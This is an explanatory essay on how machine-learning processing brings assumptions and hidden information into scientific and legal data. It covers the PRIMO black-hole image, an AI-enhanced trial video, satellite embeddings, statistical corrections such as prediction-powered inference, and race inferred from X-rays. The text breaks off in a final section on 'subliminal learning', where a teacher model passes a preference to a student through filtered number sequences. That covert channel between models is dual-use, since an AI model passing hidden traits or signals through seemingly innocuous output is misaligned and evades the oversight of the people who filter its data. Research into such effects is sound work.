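### Assumptions inside an image of a black hole

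In April 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope observed M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, with seven instruments at five sites. Pairs of instruments further apart measure finer detail, but the telescope left most spatial frequencies unmeasured, so any image from these data depends on a prior. For the famous 2019 image, astronomers used general priors, such as a preference for smooth or compact pictures. In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023), Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues used a prior learned from simulations to make a sharper image from the same observations.

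Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I*, explain the method:

1. Simulate hot, magnetised gas around a black hole with 30 combinations of density, temperature and magnetic field, and take 1,024 snapshots from each simulation. This gives 30,720 pictures.
2. Blur the pictures to remove structure far too fine for the telescope, and give them all the same total brightness.
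3. Find a small set of patterns, called components, that add up to something close to any of the pictures. The first looks like the average picture, the second makes the ring thicker or thinner, and the next two make one side brighter. Twenty components account for 99 percent of the variation.
4. Search for the weights a₁ to a₂₀ that best fit the telescope's measurements. The search also adjusts the size and orientation of the image.
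5. Use the same weights to calculate the frequencies that the telescope didn't measure.

If u₁ to u₂₀ are the components, the result is

image = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a₂₀u₂₀

Suppose that in every simulation, the signal at one unmeasured frequency is half the signal at a measured one. If the telescope measures 10 at the measured frequency, PRIMO fills in 5 at the unmeasured one. The measurements can't be used to check the 5, which is right if the gas around M87* behaves like the simulated gas.

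Some features of the image depend on the simulations more than others. The ring's diameter, 41.5 microarcseconds, can be checked without them. The signal from a thin ring falls to its first minimum at a telescope separation that depends on the ring's diameter, and the minimum in the data corresponds to about 42 microarcseconds. The ring's width is harder to measure because the measurement depends on the longest separations, where there are few data. Earlier methods could show only that the width was at most about half the diameter. PRIMO gives less than a quarter, and this improvement relies partly on the simulations.

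The image also shows a faint extension at the bottom of the ring. The extension changes with the number of components, and its brightness varies among images that fit the data well. Medeiros and colleagues write that it may be real and that such features are common in simulations, but that the data don't require it. Someone who downloads only the image won't see these caveats.

PRIMO's components link coarse structure to fine structure, some of which is too fine for the telescope to resolve and can't yet be checked by any other method. Medeiros and colleagues therefore also published a version blurred to the telescope's resolution. Blurring mainly removes frequencies higher than the longest separation between telescopes can measure. It keeps what PRIMO filled in between the measured frequencies, so the blurred image still depends on the simulations.

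The new image matches the 2019 image in the size of the ring, its dark centre and its brighter southern side. This is weaker support than it seems, because all the simulations used a black hole with a mass of 6.5 billion suns, a figure consistent with both the motions of nearby stars and the 2019 analysis of the same observations. Doboszewski and Elder point out that PRIMO therefore partly assumes the earlier result. An undetected fault in the 2017 data could also affect both images.

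The argument isn't completely circular, though. PRIMO can rescale its components over a sixfold range, so the data could have led to a much larger or smaller ring. The agreement about the diameter is therefore fairly good evidence. The agreement that there is a ring at all is weaker evidence, because the components mostly describe variations on a ring.

PRIMO would be less safe for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. In 2022 the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration compared simulations of this black hole with eleven observational results, and no simulation matched them all. Six seemed to match at first, but each failed at least one test when the collaboration ran it for longer. Astronomers can't tell whether the simulations leave out some physics or one of the eleven results is wrong. A clear group of simulations does match the observations of M87*. Doboszewski and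 Elder conclude, citing Parker, that training data can be adequate for one black hole and inadequate for another.

PRIMO contains no deep network, and anyone can plot its twenty components and look up their weights. The opacity comes from the simulations used to train it, which are so complex that scientists can't trace their failures to particular assumptions. Replacing a neural network with a readable method doesn't solve this problem if the training data still come from a process that nobody can follow.

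The remedy is to record what was in the training set and keep the original measurements, so that others can reanalyse them with different assumptions. PRIMO was possible only because the collaboration had kept the 2017 data, which it had since calibrated better. In 2022 Pravita Hallur and colleagues learned components from random blobs instead of simulated black holes. According to Doboszewski and Elder, these components could still reproduce images of black holes, but the method needed more of them. More components mean more weights to estimate, and sparse data leave more of those weights uncertain, so weaker assumptions usually produce a less detailed image.

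### Invented detail in a murder trial

In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot five people outside a bar near Seattle, killing three. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone. The video was blurry, so Puloka's lawyers hired a videographer to improve it with Topaz Video AI, a program that uses machine learning to enlarge and sharpen video. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's article for defence lawyers, reports that the videographer had no forensic training. He didn't know which videos the program had been trained on and couldn't explain how it worked.

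A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the program had increased the number of pixels about 16 times, which means it had calculated about 15 pixels for every one from the camera. That proves little by itself, because ordinary enlargement also calculates new pixels. Linear interpolation always puts a pixel with a brightness of 15 halfway between pixels with brightnesses of 10 and 20, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. A network might put a sharp edge there instead, because its training videos often had edges in similar places. The analyst's better point was that the program had added new information to the film and removed some of the original.

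Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes this as apparently the first ruling on the question. Washington's courts accept a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it, and McCullough found that forensic video analysts had not reviewed or accepted this one and could not reproduce its results. He also worried about "a time-consuming trial within a trial" over the program's reliability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues*. The jury saw the original film and convicted Puloka in May 2024.

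A picture that looks more realistic can be less accurate. Resch cites a mathematical result from 2024 that restored images can't look perfectly realistic without at least doubling the unavoidable uncertainty about the scene. A similar doubling happens to the squared error in the earlier example with two pixels, where the true picture was (10, 0) in 70 percent of cases and (0, 10) in the rest. If a network always outputs the average, (7, 3), its expected squared error per pixel is

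0.7 × 3² + 0.3 × 7² = 21

For its pictures to look like real ones, the network must output (10, 0) 70 percent of the time and (0, 10) 30 percent of the time. The input doesn't show which is right, so the network is wrong in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of cases, and the expected squared error per pixel is 0.42 × 10² = 42. Jurors would probably still find these sharper pictures more convincing.

By December 2025 no appeal court had reversed McCullough's ruling, and Resch knew of no published American decision that allowed video enhanced in this way as trial evidence. Federal courts' existing standards for expert witnesses may not apply to AI evidence if, for example, the witness only ran a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a Rule 707 that, if adopted, would require the side offering such evidence to show that it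 is reliable, ordinarily by calling an expert. The committee's draft note lists "function creep", which means using a system for purposes its makers didn't intend, among the dangers.

In May 2026 the committee decided to study the draft further instead of recommending it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. The rule would not have covered Puloka's case anyway, because he was tried in a state court and his lawyers did call an expert.

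The court could exclude the enhanced video without losing the evidence because the original still existed. If someone had overwritten it, the court would have had to choose between a doubtful video and none. A ten-second video takes up little storage, but CMS can't store most of what its detector measures. People who process a video should also record the program's version and settings, although Resch warns that some tools give different results each time they process the same file.

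An analyst can also test a program for the new purpose. She could film similar scenes with a good camera, reduce the films to the quality of the phone's, enhance them with the program and count the details it gets wrong. This takes an expert's time, and a test on scenes filmed in daylight would be little evidence of how well the program handles footage of a shooting at night.

### Satellite data without named quantities

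Jurors can at least tell what an enhanced video is supposed to show, but many people now use satellite data in which the individual numbers have no stated meaning. The data come from AlphaEarth Foundations, a neural network that Google DeepMind announced in July 2025. DeepMind trained it on optical and radar images, laser measurements, climate data and other sources. For each year starting in 2017, it describes every 10-by-10-metre square of land with a list of 64 numbers. The list is called an embedding, and similar places have similar embeddings.

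A geographer who wants to map maize can label a few hundred fields and fit a small model to their embeddings, which is much easier than training a network on raw images. DeepMind reported that AlphaEarth's error rate was on average 24 percent lower than that of the other methods tested.

Older satellite measures are easier to interpret. One common measure of vegetation is

(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

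Green leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb most red light. A field that reflects 50 percent of near-infrared light and 10 percent of red light has a vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.67, while bare soil that reflects 30 and 25 percent has an index of 0.09. If a crop map goes wrong, someone can look at these values and work out why. AlphaEarth's values are labelled only A00 to A63, which doesn't show what each one measures.

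There is a mathematical reason why single numbers in an embedding often mean little. People usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

The two-number vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every number but leaves the similarity at 0.96. Training that depends only on such comparisons therefore does not favour making any one number stand for height or rainfall.

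Researchers have begun to interpret AlphaEarth's embeddings by testing how well they predict measured quantities such as elevation and temperature. These tests can show what information the 64 numbers in each embedding contain, but not which part of it a later model uses. If all the labelled maize fields are in valleys, a model trained on them could rely on the terrain instead of the crop and fail in a country where farmers grow maize on hillsides. There is also a risk of circular reasoning. If an ecologist maps a tree species with these embeddings and then finds that it grows mostly in warm places, part of that pattern may come from the climate data used to train AlphaEarth.

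The most useful remedy is to test the data again for each new place and purpose. If a map is about 90 percent accurate, measuring its accuracy to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes roughly 385 randomly chosen locations. Doing this separately for ten regions takes about 3,850. Somebody has to visit these locations or find reliable records of them, which is the kind of work that embeddings were supposed to save.

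### Users whom the producers don't know

DeepMind can't know everyone who uses AlphaEarth's data or what they use them for. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a similar problem inside companies. An *undeclared consumer* is a program that uses a network's output without the network's maintainers knowing, so they can't warn the program's owners before making a change.

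Improving a network can harm people who reuse its output. Suppose a network estimates the heights of trees from satellite images, and its estimates are always 2 metres too low. A forestry office notices this and adds 2 metres to every value. Later, the network's developers find the error and retrain the network. The new version does better in their tests, but the forestry office still adds 2 metres, so its heights are now 2 metres too high. Sculley and colleagues warned that this kind of problem can arise when a later model has adapted to a faulty input and someone corrects the input without telling anyone.

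Retraining can cause more trouble with embeddings, because a new version of the network may arrange its numbers differently. Suppose a small model uses only the first number as its score for maize, so the embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8. If retraining rotates every embedding by a quarter turn, this one becomes (−0.6, 0.8) and scores −0.6. The new embeddings are as good as the old ones for comparing places, but the old maize model no longer works. A change this large is easy to notice, while a slight shift in a few numbers could go undetected and distort a map for years.

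An undeclared consumer can also affect the network it depends on. A 2014 paper by much the same group at Google gives the example of a model that predicts how often people will click on a headline. Another program starts using this prediction to choose the headline's type size. Larger headlines get more clicks, so the model learns to predict more clicks, and the program enlarges the headlines again. Neither team would find the cause by looking only at its own program.

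Companies can prevent some of this by giving only registered teams access to a network's output. Registration is less practical for public data, which are valuable largely because anyone can use them without asking. For these data, it is better to publish each version under its own number and leave it unchanged, so that users can test their own models on a new version and decide when to switch.

Keeping old versions requires storage. AlphaEarth covers about 1.4 trillion squares a year, so even at one byte per number, each year's embeddings take up about 90 terabytes, and every additional version needs as much again. Old versions also keep their known errors. If the forestry office keeps using the old tree heights, it avoids the sudden change, but its staff have to remember to add the 2 metres.

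## Can statistics computed from processed data be corrected?

The forestry office could correct its tree heights by adding 2 metres because every estimate was too low by the same amount. A network's errors are usually less uniform, but researchers can still correct many totals, averages and regressions computed from its output if they know the true values for a small sample of the same data.

### An accurate map with the wrong total

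Suppose a region has 100,000 map tiles, of which 10 percent are forest. A network labels the tiles using satellite images. It finds 90 percent of the forest tiles and rejects 95 percent of the others:

| True type | Labelled forest | Labelled other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Other | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |
| Total | 13,500 | 86,500 | 100,000 |

The network labels 94.5 percent of the tiles correctly, but a researcher who counts its labels will conclude that forest covers 13.5 percent of the region, over a third more than the true 10 percent. The errors don't cancel out because there are nine times as many other tiles as forest tiles. The network mislabels 5 percent of the other tiles, which adds 4,500 false forest tiles, and 10 percent of the forest tiles, which removes only 1,000.

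The usual confidence interval does not account for labelling errors. If the researcher treats the labels as observations, the standard error is √(0.135 × 0.865 / 100,000), or 0.11 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 13.3 to 13.7 percent. A bigger map would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 10 percent.

If she knows the network's two accuracy rates, she can work backwards. When the true share is p, the network labels 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) of the tiles as forest, so

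p = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.10

But the rates must be correct for this region. If the developers ran their held-out test in a region with fewer lookalikes, where the network rejected 97 percent of the other tiles, the same calculation gives 12.1 percent.

### Errors in a regression

Researchers often want to relate a map to another variable, such as temperature. Suppose that on summer afternoons the forest tiles average 26 °C and the other tiles 30 °C. If the network's errors are unrelated to temperature, the tiles it labels as forest average 27.3 °C, because two-thirds of them are real forest at 26 °C and one-third are other land at 30 °C. The tiles it labels as other average just under 30 °C, because only 1.2 percent of them are forest. The apparent difference is 2.6 degrees, about 66 percent of the true difference of 4 degrees.

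Errors unrelated to temperature can only shrink the difference, but errors related to it can push the estimate either way. For example, small lakes and dark rock might both look like forest from above. This is what happens if one or the other accounts for all the false forest tiles, while the average for all the other land stays at 30 °C:

| False forest tiles | Their temperature | Apparent difference |
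| --- | --- | --- |
| Small lakes | 22 °C | 5.7 degrees |
| Typical other land | 30 °C | 2.6 degrees |
| Dark rock | 34 °C | 1.1 degrees |

The network's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so knowing it wouldn't help a researcher decide whether her estimate is too high or too low.

Similar problems arise when forest is the outcome, for example in a study of whether roads reduce forest cover. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, give the expected result of such a regression as

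λβ + Cov(x, u) / Var(x)

where β is the true effect of x, here the presence of roads. λ is how much the network's output rises, on average, when the true value rises by one unit, and u is the remaining error. For the forest map, λ is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the effect shrinks to 85 percent if u is unrelated to roads. But if the training pictures included few roads through dense forest, the network may predict too little forest near all roads. The covariance is then negative, and roads appear to do more damage than they really do.

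Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020) warned in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning* that scientists commonly analyse predictions as if they were observations, and showed that this can lead to extreme bias. They proposed modelling the relationship between predicted and true outcomes in a small labelled sample, then using that model to adjust the later analysis. The weakness of this approach is that the model may itself be wrong.

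### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid modelling the relationship. Their method estimates an average by taking the average prediction and adding the average error that the network made on labelled examples:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum covers N unlabelled examples X̃, and f is the network. The second covers n labelled examples, where Y is the true value. If both sets come from the same source, the average prediction has the same expected value in each, so the two cancel out and leave the expected value of Y. This is true however bad the network is, provided that it wasn't trained on the labelled examples.

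Suppose surveyors visit 1,000 more tiles, chosen at random from the same region. On average, they find 10 forest tiles that the network missed and 45 tiles that it wrongly labelled as forest. The average of truth minus prediction is (10 − 45)/1,000, or −3.5 percentage points, so the corrected forest share is 13.5 − 3.5 = 10 percent.

The uncertainty comes from both sums. For a single tile, the variance of truth minus prediction is 0.055 − 0.035² = 0.0538, and the variance of the prediction is 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.1168. The standard error is therefore

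√(0.0538/1,000 + 0.1168/100,000) = 0.0074

or 0.74 percentage points. If the researcher threw away the map and used only the surveyors' labels, it would be √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 points. To reach 0.74 without the map, the surveyors would have to visit about 1,640 tiles. So the map is worth roughly 640 visits, which is useful but much less than its 100,000 tiles might suggest.

The idea is older than neural networks. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their formula for an average is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling, and they extend it to medians, regressions and other statistics. They tested it on real datasets by counting the labels that researchers would need to establish a result:

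| Claim to establish | Labels with predictions | Labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain chemical modifications are more common in disordered parts of proteins | 316 | 799 |
| More than 20 percent of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| The median expression level of a yeast gene is above 5 | 764 | 900 |

The protein study used AlphaFold's predictions. In all these cases, treating the predictions as observations gave a confidence interval that missed the true value. The savings range from 15 to 60 percent, but conditions were favourable. The researchers hid most of the labels in fully labelled data at random, so the remaining labelled examples were representative of the rest.

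The original formula can do worse than the labels alone if the network is poor. If it rejected only 85 percent of the non-forest tiles, the standard error would be 1.15 points instead of 0.95. *PPI++* (2023), a follow-up, adds a weight that determines how much the predictions count:

estimate = average label + weight × (average prediction on unlabelled tiles − average prediction on labelled tiles)

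A weight of 0 leaves out the network, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With the best weight, the standard error falls to 0.80 points for the poor network and 0.64 for the better one.

Researchers can use this to plan their fieldwork. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. For the forest map, R² is 0.56, so about 440 visits would be as good as 1,000 without the map. *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?* (Proctor, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) found that satellite images and machine learning predict about half the variation in ground measurements on average, so they might halve the fieldwork for a typical quantity.

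*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes using the probabilities a model gives to all possible answers instead of only its single predicted answer. In the forest example, the correction could then distinguish a tile the network rates 51 percent likely to be forest from one it rates 99 percent likely.

### Labels that don't represent the rest

The correction depends on the labelled sample. Suppose the researcher applies it to another region, where forest covers 40 percent of the tiles and the network still labels 90 percent of forest tiles and 5 percent of other tiles as forest. The network then labels 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39 percent of all tiles as forest, which is nearly right. Subtracting 3.5 points gives 35.5 percent, which increases the error from 1 point to 4.5 points.

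If only the proportions of the classes differ between regions, working backwards from the accuracy rates still gives the right answer, (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a version of this method to count plankton in images from 2014, basing the correction on labelled images from 2013, when plankton made up a different share. Their interval contained the true count, unlike the uncorrected one. The method would have failed if the plankton had also started to look different.

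Surveyors may also prefer tiles that are easy to reach. If half of the labelled tiles are near roads but only 10 percent of all tiles are, the researcher can multiply each roadside error by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each remote one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. This works if roadside and remote tiles are the only groups that differ and both groups have labels. Weighting cannot correct for a type of land that has no labelled tiles.

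Sometimes researchers choose an uneven sample on purpose, for example to check more of the difficult cases. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a method for this called design-based supervised learning. The researchers decide the probability π that an expert will label each item, which must never be zero. They then replace every prediction with

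f(X) + (R/π) × (Y − f(X))

where R is 1 if an expert labelled the item and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network labels a tile as forest (1), the tile had a 1 percent chance of a visit, and the surveyor finds a field (0). Its new value is 1 − 1/0.01 = −99. That makes no sense as a description of one tile, but it offsets the same mistake on 99 similar tiles that nobody visited. An ordinary regression on the new values then gives approximately correct results. In tests on 18 text-classification tasks, Egami and colleagues found little bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also covers labelled samples that researchers deliberately made uneven.

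The rule against using training data is easy to break, especially when labels are scarce. A network that had memorised the 1,000 visited tiles would make no errors on them, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 13.5 percent. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the correction. If the same labels have to be used for both training and correction, researchers can use cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès (2023) describe in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. This involves dividing the labels into groups, training a model on all the groups but one, measuring its errors on the group left out, and repeating this for each group. Zrnic and Candès found this more precise than setting aside a fixed part of the labels for training.

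### How large the bias is in satellite data

To test how much these errors matter in practice, Proctor and colleagues used six quantities across the United States, including income, forest cover and road length, for which they had both satellite predictions and reference measurements. Adding temperature and rainfall gave them 40 pairs of variables with a statistically significant relationship. They ran each regression with the reference values and again with one variable replaced by its satellite prediction.

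The median error in the estimated effect was 23 percent when the satellite variable was the explanatory variable and 10 percent when it was the outcome. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the reference result less than a quarter of the time. Most of the bias came from errors related to the other variable in the regression, and nobody can predict the direction of this kind of bias from the network's accuracy.

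A Brazilian policy shows how people can cause such errors. In 2008 the government began publishing a blacklist of municipalities with heavy deforestation and enforcing the law more strictly there. Its monitoring system couldn't detect clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, and landowners there responded by cutting smaller patches. According to that system's data, the policy reduced deforestation by 0.50 percentage points, but more detailed satellite data gave an effect over 20 percent smaller.

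Proctor and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, an established method for filling in missing data:

1. In the labelled sample, fit a formula that predicts the true value from the satellite value and the other variables in the study.
2. Use the formula to fill in the missing true values many times, adding random errors of a realistic size each time.
3. Run the regression on every completed dataset and average the results. The differences between them count towards the uncertainty.

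With 12,000 labels, this reduced the median error to 2 percent in both situations, and more than 90 percent of the confidence intervals contained the reference result. In the Brazilian case, it removed 83 percent of the bias using the detailed data for only 30 percent of the sample. Proctor and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed prediction-powered inference and other alternatives in most of their comparisons. But it depends more on a suitable formula than those alternatives do, and they tested it on continuous quantities. Yes-or-no labels like those in the forest map need a modified version.

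The correction was much less reliable with few or distant labels. With 180 labels, the median error was 13 percent. The correction still helped when the satellite variable was the explanatory variable, but when it was the outcome, the uncorrected data gave better results until there were about 500 labels. When the labels were far away because the labelled and unlabelled areas were squares about 1,600 kilometres wide, the median error for explanatory variables rose to 24 percent.

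Labels from neighbouring tiles, like several scans of the same patient, may not be independent. If the surveyors label ten adjacent tiles at each of 100 places, and the network makes the same error on all ten, the standard error of the forest share is 2.3 points, instead of the 0.74 expected from 1,000 independent labels. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) studies when corrections remain valid if a map's errors are spatially correlated. It also distinguishes adjusting a map for an average from adjusting it for a regression. Subtracting 3.5 points corrects the total forest area but leaves the temperature difference at 2.6 degrees.

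### Language models as annotators

Social scientists have a similar problem when they use language models to label texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the conclusion from human labels:

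| Source of labels | Found a difference when human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, a small model | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to cases with and without a difference in the human labels. The first column is the most worrying, because the models created false differences in about a quarter of the cases. Errors unrelated to the groups would mostly hide differences, as random labels do, and rarely create them, so this result suggests that the models often made different mistakes on the two groups. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than the small model but was no better at avoiding false ones.

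Even a model that scored 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure for one task led to wrong conclusions 50 percent of the time. Researchers could also cheat by choosing the model and prompt that gave the result they wanted. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference this way for 94 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed none.

These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and errors were most common close to that threshold, where a new set of human labels might also have changed the result. They created about half of the hypotheses by splitting texts by keywords or similar criteria instead of using the original studies' groups. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may label more accurately. But the larger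 models in the study improved less and less with size, so researchers can't assume a newer model solves the problem without comparing its labels with human ones.

The corrections worked only partly. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels gave false differences in 30 to 38 percent of cases. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to the intended 5 percent with 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed more of the real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 percent.

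This seems to conflict with *PPI++*, whose theory and experiments indicate that a well-chosen weight is essentially never worse than using labels alone. One likely reason is that researchers have to estimate the weight and the errors from the same few labels, which adds noise. Correction can also help little if the predictions account for little of the variation in the human labels. It is much more promising for satellite maps with an R² of 0.5 and thousands of labels than for a subtle political judgement with 100 labels.

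### What no correction can do without ground truth

If nobody checks any tiles, there is no way to tell which of these situations produced a map with 13.5 percent of its tiles labelled as forest:

| True forest share | Forest tiles found | Other tiles rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 15% | 90% | 100% |

More unlabelled images won't help, because all three rows predict the same count. The researcher needs either labels from the region or a good reason to believe that accuracy rates from elsewhere apply there.

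The labels also have to be right. If the surveyors label the same satellite images from the office and mistake the same orchards for forest, they will agree with the network, the correction will be zero, and the estimate will still be 13.5 percent. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the expert labels. Random mistakes are less harmful. In Proctor's experiments on explanatory variables, multiple imputation had less bias than the uncorrected satellite data until the variance of the label errors reached half the variation in the labels.

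Even a perfect correction fixes only the statistic, not the individual tiles' labels. The researcher may know that forest covers 10 percent of the region, but a third of the tiles labelled as forest are still something else, and she can't tell which ones without checking them. The corrected total won't prevent an official who uses the same map from fining the wrong landowners for clearing forest.

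## Can processed data carry hidden information?

Processed data can contain information that nobody meant to include, even if every label is correct. Researchers can find a network's errors by comparing its output with the truth, and then correct for them, but this comparison can miss hidden information. For example, the concept scores leaked whether a digit was odd or even. A network can pass on information from the raw readings, such as a patient's sex, without anyone noticing. It can also add information about itself, which matters mainly when people use its output to train another network.

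### Sex, age and heart disease in pictures of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict other facts about the patients. Holm used this study to show how a black box can suggest ideas. The researchers tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from an American screening service.

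The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. In the British group, their age estimates were off by an average of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. They were less successful with smoking (AUC of 0.71), and their blood pressure estimates were only moderately better than guessing the average.

Another network predicted who would have a heart attack or similar event within five years with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a risk calculator that European doctors use. Only 150 people in the test group had such an event, so both figures are uncertain. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and since networks can estimate age from the photograph, much of the prediction may reflect age.

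Preprocessing doesn't necessarily remove hidden information. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) describes a study in which researchers predicted high blood pressure from retinal photographs. When they replaced the photographs with automatically extracted maps of the blood vessels, the predictions improved to an AUC of 0.65. The predictions were still weak, but the improvement shows that segmentation can preserve a signal and even make it easier to use.

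### Race in X-rays

Radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, a study that a journal published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author, found that ordinary networks can. The researchers used chest X-rays of about 244,000 patients from three American collections, together with the race that each patient had reported. They trained a network on each collection and tested it on the other two. They also tried to predict race from damaged images and from other information about the patients:

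| What the model received | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| X-rays from another collection | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| A list of the patient's diagnoses, without the X-ray | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Body mass index, without the X-ray | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The networks therefore weren't just recognising a hospital, as some of the pneumonia networks had done, and differences in disease or weight don't explain the result. When the researchers shrank the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels, the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. When they filtered out the large shapes and left only fine texture, people could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but a network could still predict race from it. The information didn't come from any single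 part of the chest. Banerjee and colleagues couldn't find out what the networks were using.

Blurring and noise reduced the AUC most, but the drop may overstate how much information they removed, because the researchers degraded only the test images. A network trained on blurred X-rays might do better. In any case, a hospital can't use blurring as a remedy if it also hides the disease.

### Why leaving out a column isn't enough

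Organisations often try to stop a model from using race by leaving it out of the data. This doesn't work if the model can infer race from the remaining data.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict from X-rays which patients its doctors would refer to a specialist. The doctors referred 80 percent of white patients with a certain disease but only 60 percent of Black patients who were equally ill, and the two groups are the same size. If the model can detect only the disease, it gives every patient who has it a score of 0.7. If it can also recover race from the X-ray, it gives white patients with the disease 0.8 and Black patients with the disease 0.6. With those scores, a rule that refers everyone above 0.65 would refer all the white patients with the disease and none of the Black patients with it, a far larger disparity than in the doctors' own referrals.

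Nobody could discover this by reading the rule, and a radiologist wouldn't see it in the X-rays. The hospital could find it by comparing referrals for equally ill patients of different races, but only if it had recorded their race. It therefore makes sense to keep race out of the model's inputs but available to the people who check the model.

### What stored embeddings reveal

Many organisations store a network's internal numbers instead of its final labels, as DeepMind does with AlphaEarth's embeddings. Banerjee and colleagues showed that such numbers can reveal a patient's race even when the network wasn't trained to recognise it. They replaced the last layer of a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays, keeping its other weights fixed, and trained the new layer to predict race from the internal numbers. It did so with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86.

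This doesn't prove that the network used race in its diagnoses, but any model built on the stored numbers could use it. The list of diagnoses in the table revealed much less. Passing on a few named labels is therefore safer than sharing an embedding, although the labels may leave out information that a later user needs.

People can sometimes also recover much of the original input. In 2016 Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a network to reconstruct photographs from the internal numbers of the image classifier AlexNet. They recovered colours and rough outlines even from AlexNet's final list of class probabilities. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues reconstructed short texts from their embeddings and got 92 percent of them exactly right.

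How much anyone can recover depends partly on the size of the embedding. An embedding of 64 numbers, at one byte each, holds 512 bits. An uncompressed X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels takes about two million bits, so an exact copy won't usually fit. A yes-or-no attribute needs only one bit, so an embedding can be too small for anyone to reconstruct the picture from it and still reveal the patient's sex.

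### How a preference passes through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, such as 145, 267, 389.
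3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls.

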